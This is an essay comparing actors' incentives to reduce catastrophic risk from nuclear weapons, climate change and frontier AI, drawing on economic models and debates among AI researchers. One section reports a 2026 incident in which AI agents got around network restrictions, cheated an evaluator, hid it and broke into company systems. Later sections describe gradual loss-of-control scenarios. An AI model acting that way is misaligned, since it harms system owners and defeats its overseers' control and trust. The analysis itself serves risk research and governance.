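# Incentives of Developers, Firms and States to Reduce Catastrophic Risk: Nuclear Weapons, Climate Change and AI

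## Three dangerous technologies and who decides about them

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Some catastrophic risks, such as an asteroid strike, come from nature. The risks from nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) come from what people build, and people could reduce them by building less, building more carefully, or stopping. An actor is any scientist, employee, firm or state whose decisions change the risk.

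The actors differ considerably between technologies, as does the time between their decisions and the harm. These differences are relevant to the general claim that builders of dangerous technology are easier to bring to agreement if they would die in the catastrophe than if they would mostly escape it.

### Nuclear weapons

The catastrophe here is a large nuclear war. Blast, burns and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, but much of the global harm would come from fire. Burning cities give off soot, and a hot enough fire can carry it into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where no rain washes it out. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, the soot would stay there for years and block sunlight. The land would cool quickly, rainfall would shift within about two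 weeks, and harvests would shrink. Scientists first warned of this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s, and their work implied that it would reach virtually every country, including those that took no part in the war.

It is uncertain how bad the effects of a nuclear war would be. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. The National Academies' committee proposed scenarios with at most 2,000. It ran no model of its own, and it found gaps in knowledge at nearly every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how people would behave afterwards. Larger amounts of soot still give very grim results. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a meeting report from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works against nuclear weapons, describes cooling that in some scenarios exceeds that of the last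 ice age at its coldest, along with severe damage to farming and fisheries.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Within each government, few people can decide to use the weapons. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch.

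The order to fire is only the last decision. Long before any crisis, governments choose how many warheads to build and how many to keep ready, and those choices affect how likely a war is and how deadly it would be. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from one of those countries to the other, so the first deaths would come within an hour of the order, and hunger would follow within months. Decisions about arsenals take effect over decades. The United States had planned to retire its Minuteman III missile in the mid-2030s but will now keep it until at least 2050 because the replacement is late. The president in 2050 will therefore inherit a missile from officials who left office decades earlier.

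### Climate change

The dangerous technology in climate change is the burning of coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide and warms the planet. The catastrophe would be many harms rather than a single event. With enough warming, harvests would fail in several regions at once, the sea would flood coastal cities, and parts of the tropics would become too hot for outdoor work. Some changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet, would be irreversible within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

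A "carbon budget" is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before the world reaches a given level of warming. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, puts the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. Total emissions in 2026 come to about 43.3 billion tonnes, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years. The budget for 2°C is 1,035 billion tonnes, which would last 24 years. The danger grows with each further fraction of a degree rather than jumping at either threshold.

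Climate change depends on the decisions of a great many people, companies and governments. Billions of people add to emissions when they drive, heat a house or pour concrete. Companies choose how much coal, oil and gas to extract, and about two hundred governments tax, subsidise or restrict the result. China accounts for 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions, the United States for 13, India for 8 and the European Union for 6. An agreement among those four and Japan would still leave out well over a third of the total.

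The harm from carbon dioxide also comes late, because the gas stays in the air for centuries. Warming depends on the total that has built up, so no one can match a particular flood to a particular power station. A minister who approves a coal plant this year will be out of office, and quite possibly dead, before most of the damage from its emissions occurs.

### Frontier AI

"Frontier" models are the most capable AI systems of the day, and the companies that build them are called frontier AI companies. These systems could contribute to several catastrophes. For example, terrorists might use one to design a biological weapon. The catastrophe most specific to AI is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them.

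*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, lists three conditions for humans to lose control of AI. The systems would need abilities that can undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think the outcome could be human extinction. Others find the scenario implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch the behaviour in time.

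An incident in 2026 bears on that dispute. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the United Nations General Assembly. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present together in a real system. Bengio also chaired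 the *International AI Safety Report*, so that report and the panel's are not fully independent of each other. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it said that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

Very few organisations can build such systems: eleven, on a generous count. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, names the five developers with the most computing power, all of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The group's *Leading AI companies* page refers to six leading firms in China. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), so company managers make many of the decisions about safeguards and what to release. Governments can overrule them.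 The American and Chinese governments matter most, because 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives a higher count, arguing that AI development spans tens of firms and countries and that this makes its spread far harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about which models are counted. Some firms publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the firm can do almost nothing to stop them. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these open models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. So a handful of companies decide which systems are built first, but half a year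 later many more people may decide how to use similar ones. The companies matter most for loss of control, if the newest systems are the most likely to cause it, but the people who download open models also matter for terrorism and crime.

No one knows how soon harm would follow a decision. The gap can be very short, since the agents in the OpenAI incident did their damage during training and testing. A loss of control might also build up over years, as companies and armies hand over more work to systems they understand less and less. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed out that policymakers, who need evidence before they act, may therefore get it only when acting no longer helps.

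### Concern and incentive

Whether these actors take care depends on their concern and their incentives. An actor is concerned if it believes the danger is real and wants to avoid it. Its incentives are what it stands to gain or lose by a choice, whatever it believes.

A scientist at an AI company could believe the work has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, lose sleep over it, and still have an incentive to continue. The scientist receives a salary every month and owns shares that gain value when the next model ships. If the scientist resigned, the company would fill the post within weeks.

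Suppose the owners of a coal power station have never thought about the climate, and a new law makes them pay for every tonne of carbon dioxide the station emits. They install better boilers and run the plant for fewer hours because this is now cheaper, so emissions fall even though the owners aren't concerned about the climate.

Concern about a risk and an incentive to reduce it are not evidence of each other. A chief executive who sincerely warns the public about extinction has shown concern, but we cannot infer from the warning what the company would lose by slowing down. A firm with a spotless safety record may be careful only because its regulator is strict.

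### Externalities, public goods and free riding

People often have incentives to act dangerously even when nobody wants a catastrophe. Economists usually explain this with externalities, which are harms or benefits of a choice that fall on people other than the chooser. A driver who burns a tank of petrol pays for the petrol and gets the journey, but the warming it causes affects some eight billion people, nearly all of whom got nothing from the trip. Because the price of petrol leaves out most of that harm, people burn more than they would if they had to bear it themselves.

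Safety from a global catastrophe is also a public good, meaning that no one can keep others from benefiting and that one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. Public goods create an incentive to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit without helping to provide it.

Japan produces 2.5 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. If it gave up fossil fuels overnight while everyone else carried on at the 2026 rate, it would delay the point at which the world uses up its 2°C carbon budget by a little over six months, on CSIRO's figures. The Japanese would bear the entire cost but share the benefit with every other country. If instead the rest of the world made deep cuts and Japan made none, the Japanese would get nearly all of the benefit without paying for it.

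How tempting it is to leave risk reduction to others depends on how many actors there are and how much each contributes to the risk. A Japanese minister can truthfully say that Japan's emissions hardly change the outcome, but no American or Russian president can say that about their country's warheads. AI has about a dozen frontier companies, so in this respect it looks more like nuclear weapons than climate change.

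### What "easy to govern" means

People judge how easy a technology is to govern by different criteria, so a comparison needs a fixed test. Here, a technology is easy to govern if the actors reach an agreement and keep it, and the risk falls as a result. The agreement can be a treaty between states, a law that binds firms, or a pact among firms.

A promise that an actor makes alone does not meet the first condition. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues noted that most such measures remain voluntary, and a company that writes its own plan has not agreed on anything with its rivals. Agreements also lapse. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so the public no longer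 gets the official figures that the two governments released under it.

A fall in risk is the hardest part to check, because nobody can observe the probability of a nuclear war or of a loss of control over AI. Analysts have to use indirect measures, which can mislead. For example, the world's total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use is about 130 higher than a year before.

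A real fall in emissions may also owe little to any agreement. CSIRO reports that fossil emissions will probably drop by 0.4 per cent in 2026. One reason is the growth of solar and wind power, which government policy has helped. Another is that people burned less oil after the conflict with Iran disrupted energy supplies, a reduction that climate governance did not cause.

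## The argument that endangered builders will agree to restraint

If the builders of a dangerous technology would die in a catastrophe it caused, self-preservation might be enough to make them agree to prevent it. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in the discussion of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The post tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. In these stories, companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems because their rivals are doing so, and competition keeps them at it until people can no longer take back control.

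### Shulman's argument

Shulman doubted that the leading governments would let this happen. They regulate companies and invade small countries over matters far less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If they learned that AI was about to kill everyone, including their own leaders, they would have a very strong motive to stop it.

They would also have the means to slow development. At the time, the United States produced more than $20 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and Shulman noted that AI and computing were even more concentrated than the economy. A handful of governments could therefore bargain with each other and force a slowdown on everyone else. They could accept a large "tax", the extra cost of building AI safely, and still stay ahead of smaller actors.

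Shulman concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is more like avoiding nuclear war than like timing climate policy well. A government that avoids a nuclear war saves its own capital city, while cutting emissions at the ideal pace mostly benefits foreigners and people not yet born.

The argument depends on Shulman's assumption that "one-to-one alignment" works reasonably well, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its own user wants and doesn't blatantly lie to that user about a coming disaster. Each government would then have a superhuman adviser to warn it. Without such advisers, governments have to judge the danger from disputed evidence, as they do now. The argument is therefore much less reassuring to anyone who doubts that alignment will work.

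Shulman also said the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before those powers could block them. A deal between Washington and Beijing would then leave out many of the people able to cause a catastrophe. This worry is realistic because open models are close behind the best closed ones.

### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

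1. The people who decide would suffer the harm themselves.
2. They believe this in time to act on it.
3. They can hold back without losing to their rivals.
4. They are few enough to strike a bargain.
5. They can check that the others are keeping it.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. In that case, restraint is in every decision-maker's interest, and each can rely on the others to show restraint.

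Leaders who expected to survive in a shelter, or to die of old age before the harm arrived, would weigh their own gains against other people's losses, as a minister does when approving a coal plant.

Exposure to a danger also doesn't restrain people who don't believe in it. A president who thinks the warnings are exaggerated has no selfish reason to stop, even if the warnings are correct. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that favours an immediate halt to more capable AI, notes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because AI's current harms are so much smaller than the predicted ones. A smaller disaster might persuade them. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, written early in the pandemic, points out that many observers failed to foresee how strongly governments would eventually react. That is encouraging for dangers that governments can still reduce after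 a late start. A lockdown that begins three weeks late saves fewer lives, but a government that waits three weeks to shut down a hostile AI may no longer be able to do so.

Governments that believe in the danger may still be afraid to pause alone. Their rival could overtake them, and if the rival's AI kills everyone, the pause won't have saved even their own citizens. Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, argues that a half-successful moratorium is the worst of all worlds if alignment is feasible, because the careful side loses its chance to develop defences against whatever the careless side builds. Companies also risk being overtaken if they slow down alone, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the leading ones are under pressure from shareholders. Governments can solve this problem by forcing all the companies to slow down together, but nobody can force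 the United States and China to do so.

Agreement is harder with more parties because each one can refuse to join or demand something in return for joining. Two hundred governments would probably need decades to settle terms that two could negotiate directly, and a few would still free ride.

Shulman implied, but did not state, that compliance would need to be checked. Two governments might both prefer a joint pause to a race and still end up racing, because each suspects the other of running a secret project. From the outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. A state strong enough to coerce everyone else could do without a signed agreement, but it would still have to find the projects it wanted to stop.

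The argument requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only 33 per cent. The true figure could be higher because the premises support each other. Governments that believe in the danger will spend more on inspection, and a few parties are easier to inspect than many. Even if a premise is false, catastrophe may not follow, because a law or their voters may make builders hold back, whatever they expect to happen to themselves.

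### The replies to Shulman

Critch asked whether Shulman expected the Americans and the Chinese to avoid a race to the bottom in how much control they keep over their technology. Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control and safety this century until humanity died out against its will. That was well below Critch's estimate from about three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly.

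Shulman conceded in reply that, even with honest AI advisers, the two countries might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world, but thought they probably wouldn't. That view is compatible with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so the two positions were closer than they first appeared.

Another commenter questioned whether the advisers would be competent, and described a scenario in which leaders wrongly trust AI systems with military decisions. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. A crisis then sets off a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a war. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who have watched a system outperform people in many fields may assume that it is good at this one too, and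 competition gives them a reason to skip the tests. The commenter has a point, since an honest adviser can still be wrong, and alignment alone therefore does not ensure that leaders see the danger in time.

### Martin's two analogies

Martin pointed out in the same discussion that a recent write-up of AI takeover scenarios had also used nuclear weapons as the optimistic comparison and climate change as the pessimistic one.

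On the optimistic view, people will not keep deploying powerful AI through a series of worsening accidents. Expecting them to is like imagining a 1950s in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage. On the pessimistic view, AI will be too useful for people to resist taking shortcuts. Expecting them to hold back is like imagining that the whole world stopped increasing its fossil fuel use in the 1960s, at the first plausible evidence of warming.

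According to Martin, AI is like nuclear weapons if a small version of the disaster has already happened, the harm quickly follows the bad decision, and people are sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. It is more like climate change if the profits come well before the damage and the damage falls on society at large rather than on the project's backers. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were arguably a small version of the disaster, and the harm was quick. But experts still disagree about whether loss of control is plausible, so nobody can be as sure of catastrophe as a nuclear power is of retaliation.

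Martin also found some reassurance in the many times that nuclear war nearly happened, which most people would take as bad news. *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes one camp that concludes from the near misses that people can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology, and another that concludes from the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 that people handle such technology well. *we live in the luckiest timeline* objects to taking comfort from survival, because only survivors can look back, and they would find an unbroken record of survival however great the risk had been.

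Martin's answer comes from the researcher Anders Sandberg. If nuclear war would kill everyone and only luck had prevented it, most histories that came close to war in the years with the most warheads would have left no survivors. Survivors should therefore remember few near misses from those years, but there were many at the height of the Cold War. Martin infers that a strong pressure pushes events away from the worst outcome. Leaders' fear of annihilation is an obvious candidate, and it is the motive Shulman relies on.

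The near misses are still weak evidence that the pressure towards restraint is strong. If there had been twenty of them, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 36 per cent. Avoiding war by luck would therefore not be remarkable, and nobody should want to take the same risk with AI.

### Whether mutual destruction is a fair model

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shares much of Shulman's optimism but rejects the comparison with mutually assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed there was roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. One reason was that he expected the institutions developing AI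 to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Shah was then a doctoral student. He was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind when he recorded an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025, and he still expected people to see the problems coming.

Shah objected to the nuclear comparison because a nuclear standoff works by threats against the other side, whereas a destructive AI would also destroy whoever built it. A reader commenting on Bergal's (2019) summary of the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, replied that this made the comparison stronger. The reader argued that neither nuclear power wants to attack, because it would be destroyed too, and that a company has the same reason not to release a misaligned AI. The reader concluded, more pessimistically than Shulman, that if nuclear states took frightening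 risks despite the danger to themselves, AI builders might too.

Shah answered that countries race to get nuclear weapons first because the only country that has them can destroy its enemy and remain unharmed. A misaligned AI would destroy both sides no matter who released it, so nobody would gain by being first. Shah therefore considered the race for the bomb poor evidence that there will be a race for dangerous AI. The reader accepted this but maintained that in the nuclear standoff, states gravely risk their own survival for strategic reasons. Shah thought states mostly do this when one side can gain by acting alone.

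Shah is right about an AI that everyone knows to be misaligned, but real builders can't be sure whether theirs is. A government might think its new system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. In the other 90 per cent of cases, deploying first gives it a military and economic lead, so it has a reason to race. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the lead, and Shah doubted that the first human-level AI would give anyone a decisive advantage.

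### A catastrophe in small steps

Shulman's argument is most persuasive when leaders can see the catastrophe coming and refuse to cause it. In Critch's "Production Web" story, leaders never get a clear moment to refuse. Companies buy software to help managers, then let it replace them, because firms that don't automate fall behind. The automated firms trade with each other faster than regulators can follow, and their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the firms do any harm. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them, so farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

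Everyone in the story, including the directors and the ministers, is fully exposed to the harm, but no single step seems dangerous enough to justify a treaty. If each of a hundred steps adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently losing control, each may seem worth accepting for cheaper goods, yet the combined chance is nearly one in ten. In one version of the story, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose influence. Some people do eventually ask for a shutdown, but governments could achieve it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The harm is as total as in the worst nuclear war, but its timing is closer to that of climate change.

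Critch and Shulman agreed that a bargain could prevent this but disagreed about whether anything would prompt one. Critch thought the shift towards faster, less controlled companies could be subtle enough at each stage that leaders never felt the need to meet. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, asked why such companies would win at all, since people who care about human welfare can also reinvest their profits, and keeping human values seemed to be very little disadvantage. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy the ruthless companies or invest in them. Christiano still wanted to know what had made those companies better at gaining influence in the first place.

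Shah's figure of 90 per cent did not cover this case, because he was considering only AI systems that work against humans. He thought people might slowly hand over power to helpful systems until those systems ran the entire economy.

In later comments, Martin argued that governments in the Production Web story would have capable AI too. A candidate for office could ask an AI strategist whether the process would kill everyone within twenty years, and campaign on the answer. The police could arrest anyone who did business with a rogue system. Martin claimed only that each of these responses had more than a 1 per cent chance. That is enough to show that the story isn't inevitable, but it gives little indication of how likely it is. Martin saw no strong default in either direction.

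## How much of the catastrophe falls on the person who decides

Shulman assumes that the people who decide would suffer the harm themselves. Human extinction would certainly kill them, but it would kill everyone else too. An actor's exposure, the share of the total loss that falls on that actor, would therefore be tiny even for the most powerful person on Earth.

### The selfish decision rule

A selfish actor goes ahead with a risky project if the private gain is larger than the added probability of catastrophe multiplied by the actor's own loss. Someone deciding on behalf of society would make the same comparison but count everyone's gains and losses. The two decisions can differ when the actor gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses.

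Suppose the founder of an AI company is deciding whether to release a system that would bring the world $10 trillion of benefits but add 1 per cent to the chance of extinction. If each of the world's eight billion people values their life at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and a 1 per cent chance of it would cost $80 trillion in expectation. That is eight times the benefit, so releasing the system would be much worse for the world than not releasing it.

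The founder would gain $1 billion from releasing the system. If the founder values survival at $10 billion, ten thousand times as much as other people value theirs, the founder's expected loss is $100 million. That leaves a net gain of $900 million, so the founder releases the system.

With these figures, the founder would accept any risk below 10 per cent, while the world should refuse any risk above 0.125 per cent. The limits are so far apart because the founder receives one ten-thousandth of the benefit but bears only one eight-hundred-thousandth of the loss.

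If everyone instead got an equal share of the $10 trillion, each person would receive $1,250 against an expected loss of $10,000, so everyone would refuse. The founder, whose expected loss is $100 million, would refuse too. The system would be as dangerous as before and would kill the same people. The founder was willing to take the risk in the original case because the gains were concentrated, even though the founder would have died along with everyone else.

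The figures are invented, and some are easy to dispute. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Using that figure for everyone would make the world's loss ten times larger but would not change the founder's decision. The figure for the founder's gain is more doubtful. Someone who already has several billion dollars may benefit little from another billion, but founders may also want influence or a place in history, which are hard to value in dollars.

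### Why people who dislike extinction might still risk it

The founder in the example is selfish. But AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that even people who care unusually much about humanity's future may take such risks, because what they personally lose by adding to the risk can be small compared with what they gain, and coordination problems make that loss smaller still.

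In one of Grace's examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humans, and doesn't want this to happen. But a single legal case makes hardly any difference, and the client isn't willing to pay thousands of dollars to avoid such a small harm.

Another example is a developer who could release the largest model yet or try to call off the project. The developer expects that models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. The developer values humanity's future at less than ten times their own career, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it counts for less than a tenth of a career. Cancelling the project would damage their career by more than that, so the developer carries on.

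Coordination problems arise when people expect others to take the risk anyway. If rivals would cause the catastrophe regardless, a person who also takes the risk does not add to it, so holding back seems to achieve little.

Grace expects these situations to be common if advanced AI is dangerous. In many scenarios the harm comes decades after the decisions, and people usually care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. As evidence, AI Impacts points out that people rarely give large parts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Many people also say they don't value humanity's long-term survival for its own sake.

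The argument is convincing, but the examples call for different remedies. The client is much like a driver filling up with petrol, one of millions who each add a trace of risk, and only a rule that covers them all would do much good. The developer is one of a few people whose choice might decide the outcome, and a 1 per cent risk is enormous when everyone's life is at stake. That choice also depends heavily on how much the developer cares about humanity's future. Someone who valued it more than a hundred times as much as their own career would cancel the project even if doing so ended that career. Sincere concern can therefore restrain a developer, but it has to be very strong when each separate risk looks small.

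### Is the problem really ignorance?

One objection to this argument is that AI isn't much like pollution. The owner of a chemical plant can live upstream of the river it poisons, but AI developers share the risk of extinction with everyone else, so it isn't obvious that a rational and fully informed developer would want to race. On this view, the main problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do to the world over several decades, and developers may act unwisely without having any incentive to act badly. Governments should then pay for research into AI's likely effects, whereas the usual remedy for an externality is a tax.

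The objection is right about large risks. The founder in the worked example would refuse any risk above 10 per cent. If the true risk were 20 per cent and the founder believed it was 2 per cent, better information would be enough to prevent the release.

Better information doesn't change the decision when the true risk is 1 per cent. The founder knows the exact odds and still releases the system, because the founder doesn't count the other eight billion deaths. An externality remains even when the person who causes it is also harmed. So ignorance is the main problem for risks big enough to deter a founder who understands them, while externalities are the main problem for smaller risks, which may still be far too big for the world to accept.

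AI executives appear to be aware of the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 10 to 25 per cent, and have kept building it. This suggests that information alone would not stop them. It doesn't prove that externalities are the reason, because the estimates refer to the total risk from AI, and an executive who expects rivals to go ahead regardless may think that their own company adds very little to it.

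Ignorance can also make an externality harder to deal with. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, introduces externalities with a noisy bakery. The neighbours can bargain with the baker about noise, and a city government can regulate smoke. If the pollution is global, governments have to cooperate, which they do badly, especially when the benefits come now and the harm later. With AI, people don't even agree whether the product is harmful.

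The essay argues that an employee who believes AI will probably kill everyone can still justify staying, because the company would hire a replacement. One reader accepted this but asked why a chief executive who wanted to survive would keep spending the company's money on more capable AI. A chief executive's decision changes the risk far more than an employee's does, but the decision rule suggests that the chief executive may keep spending because they also have far more to gain.

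### When everyone shares the gains

In the worked example, people refuse the gamble as soon as they share the gains equally. That result depends on the gains being small. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones studies what happens when the gains are very large. He imagines a society in which everyone benefits equally from AI and faces the same risk, so nobody living can profit at anyone else's expense.

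In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. Growth of 10 per cent is ten times the 1 per cent risk, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

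How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 per cent.

Many economists assume that people are more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, and that well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, instead of the 1 that corresponds to logarithmic utility, society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, society shouldn't start at all, even with logarithmic utility.

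In the other model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting for several possible benefits, including infinite consumption and a halving of the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
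|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Risk-averse people would accept hardly any more danger for infinite wealth than for fast economic growth, because they already have most of the well-being that wealth can provide. They would accept much more danger for longer lives, because they care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI, and a cure for cancer reduces it directly.

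These results count against Shulman's argument. People who expected AI to double their lifespans could rationally accept a one-in-four chance of extinction, even though they would die in it themselves and had no special profit to make. But Jones leaves out some reasons for caution. In these models, society can't wait for AI to become safer, and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, find that if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion would often prefer never to develop AI that can do all human work.

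Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, later asked what people should pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. That is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

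The simulations give no weight to future generations, so even purely selfish people should want this spending, as long as everyone pays. An American who paid alone would bear the full cost and get a tiny share of the protection. For the same reason, Jones concludes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

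### Future people, delay and age

Extinction would also prevent anyone from being born later. People who don't exist yet can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, called extinction "the last externality" and described it as perhaps the ultimate market failure, because most of those with the largest stake in preventing it haven't been born.

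Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. On the "total view", a world with more happy lives is better, so extinction destroys an immense amount of value. On a strict "person-affecting view", an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Leigh finds it hard to believe that future lives have no value. If as many people lived after us as are alive now, and their lives counted equally, the expected loss in the worked example would double to $160 trillion, while the founder's expected loss would still be $100 million.

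Economists often discount future losses at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Leigh objects to discounting lives this way because, at 5 per cent, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today combined.

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh also argues that a company keeps much of the profit from a more capable model, whereas the benefits of a better safeguard also go to its rivals and future generations. Leigh therefore expects firms and governments to spend too much on capabilities and too little on defence, even if no one wants a catastrophe.

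A builder bears even less of the harm if the disaster comes long after the release. If a 70-year-old chief executive releases a system that leads to disaster 30 years later, they will probably have died of other causes by then. A child born in the year of the release would be 30 and could lose 50 years of life.

Age can also give people a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when people alive today should want AI far more capable than humans to be developed, if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

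People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 per cent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

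By the same arithmetic, old people have more reason to gamble. If the gamble offers 20 extra years of life, someone with ten years left gains on average by accepting any risk below 67 per cent, but someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25 per cent. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor should also prefer an earlier launch. Grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want to launch sooner for their parents' sake, and Bostrom expects these feelings roughly to cancel out.

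In Bostrom's fuller models, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is more than nine years. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent lengthens these delays to about two and a half years and eleven years. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after a superintelligence exists but before people deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. He doesn't recommend any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse.

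*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

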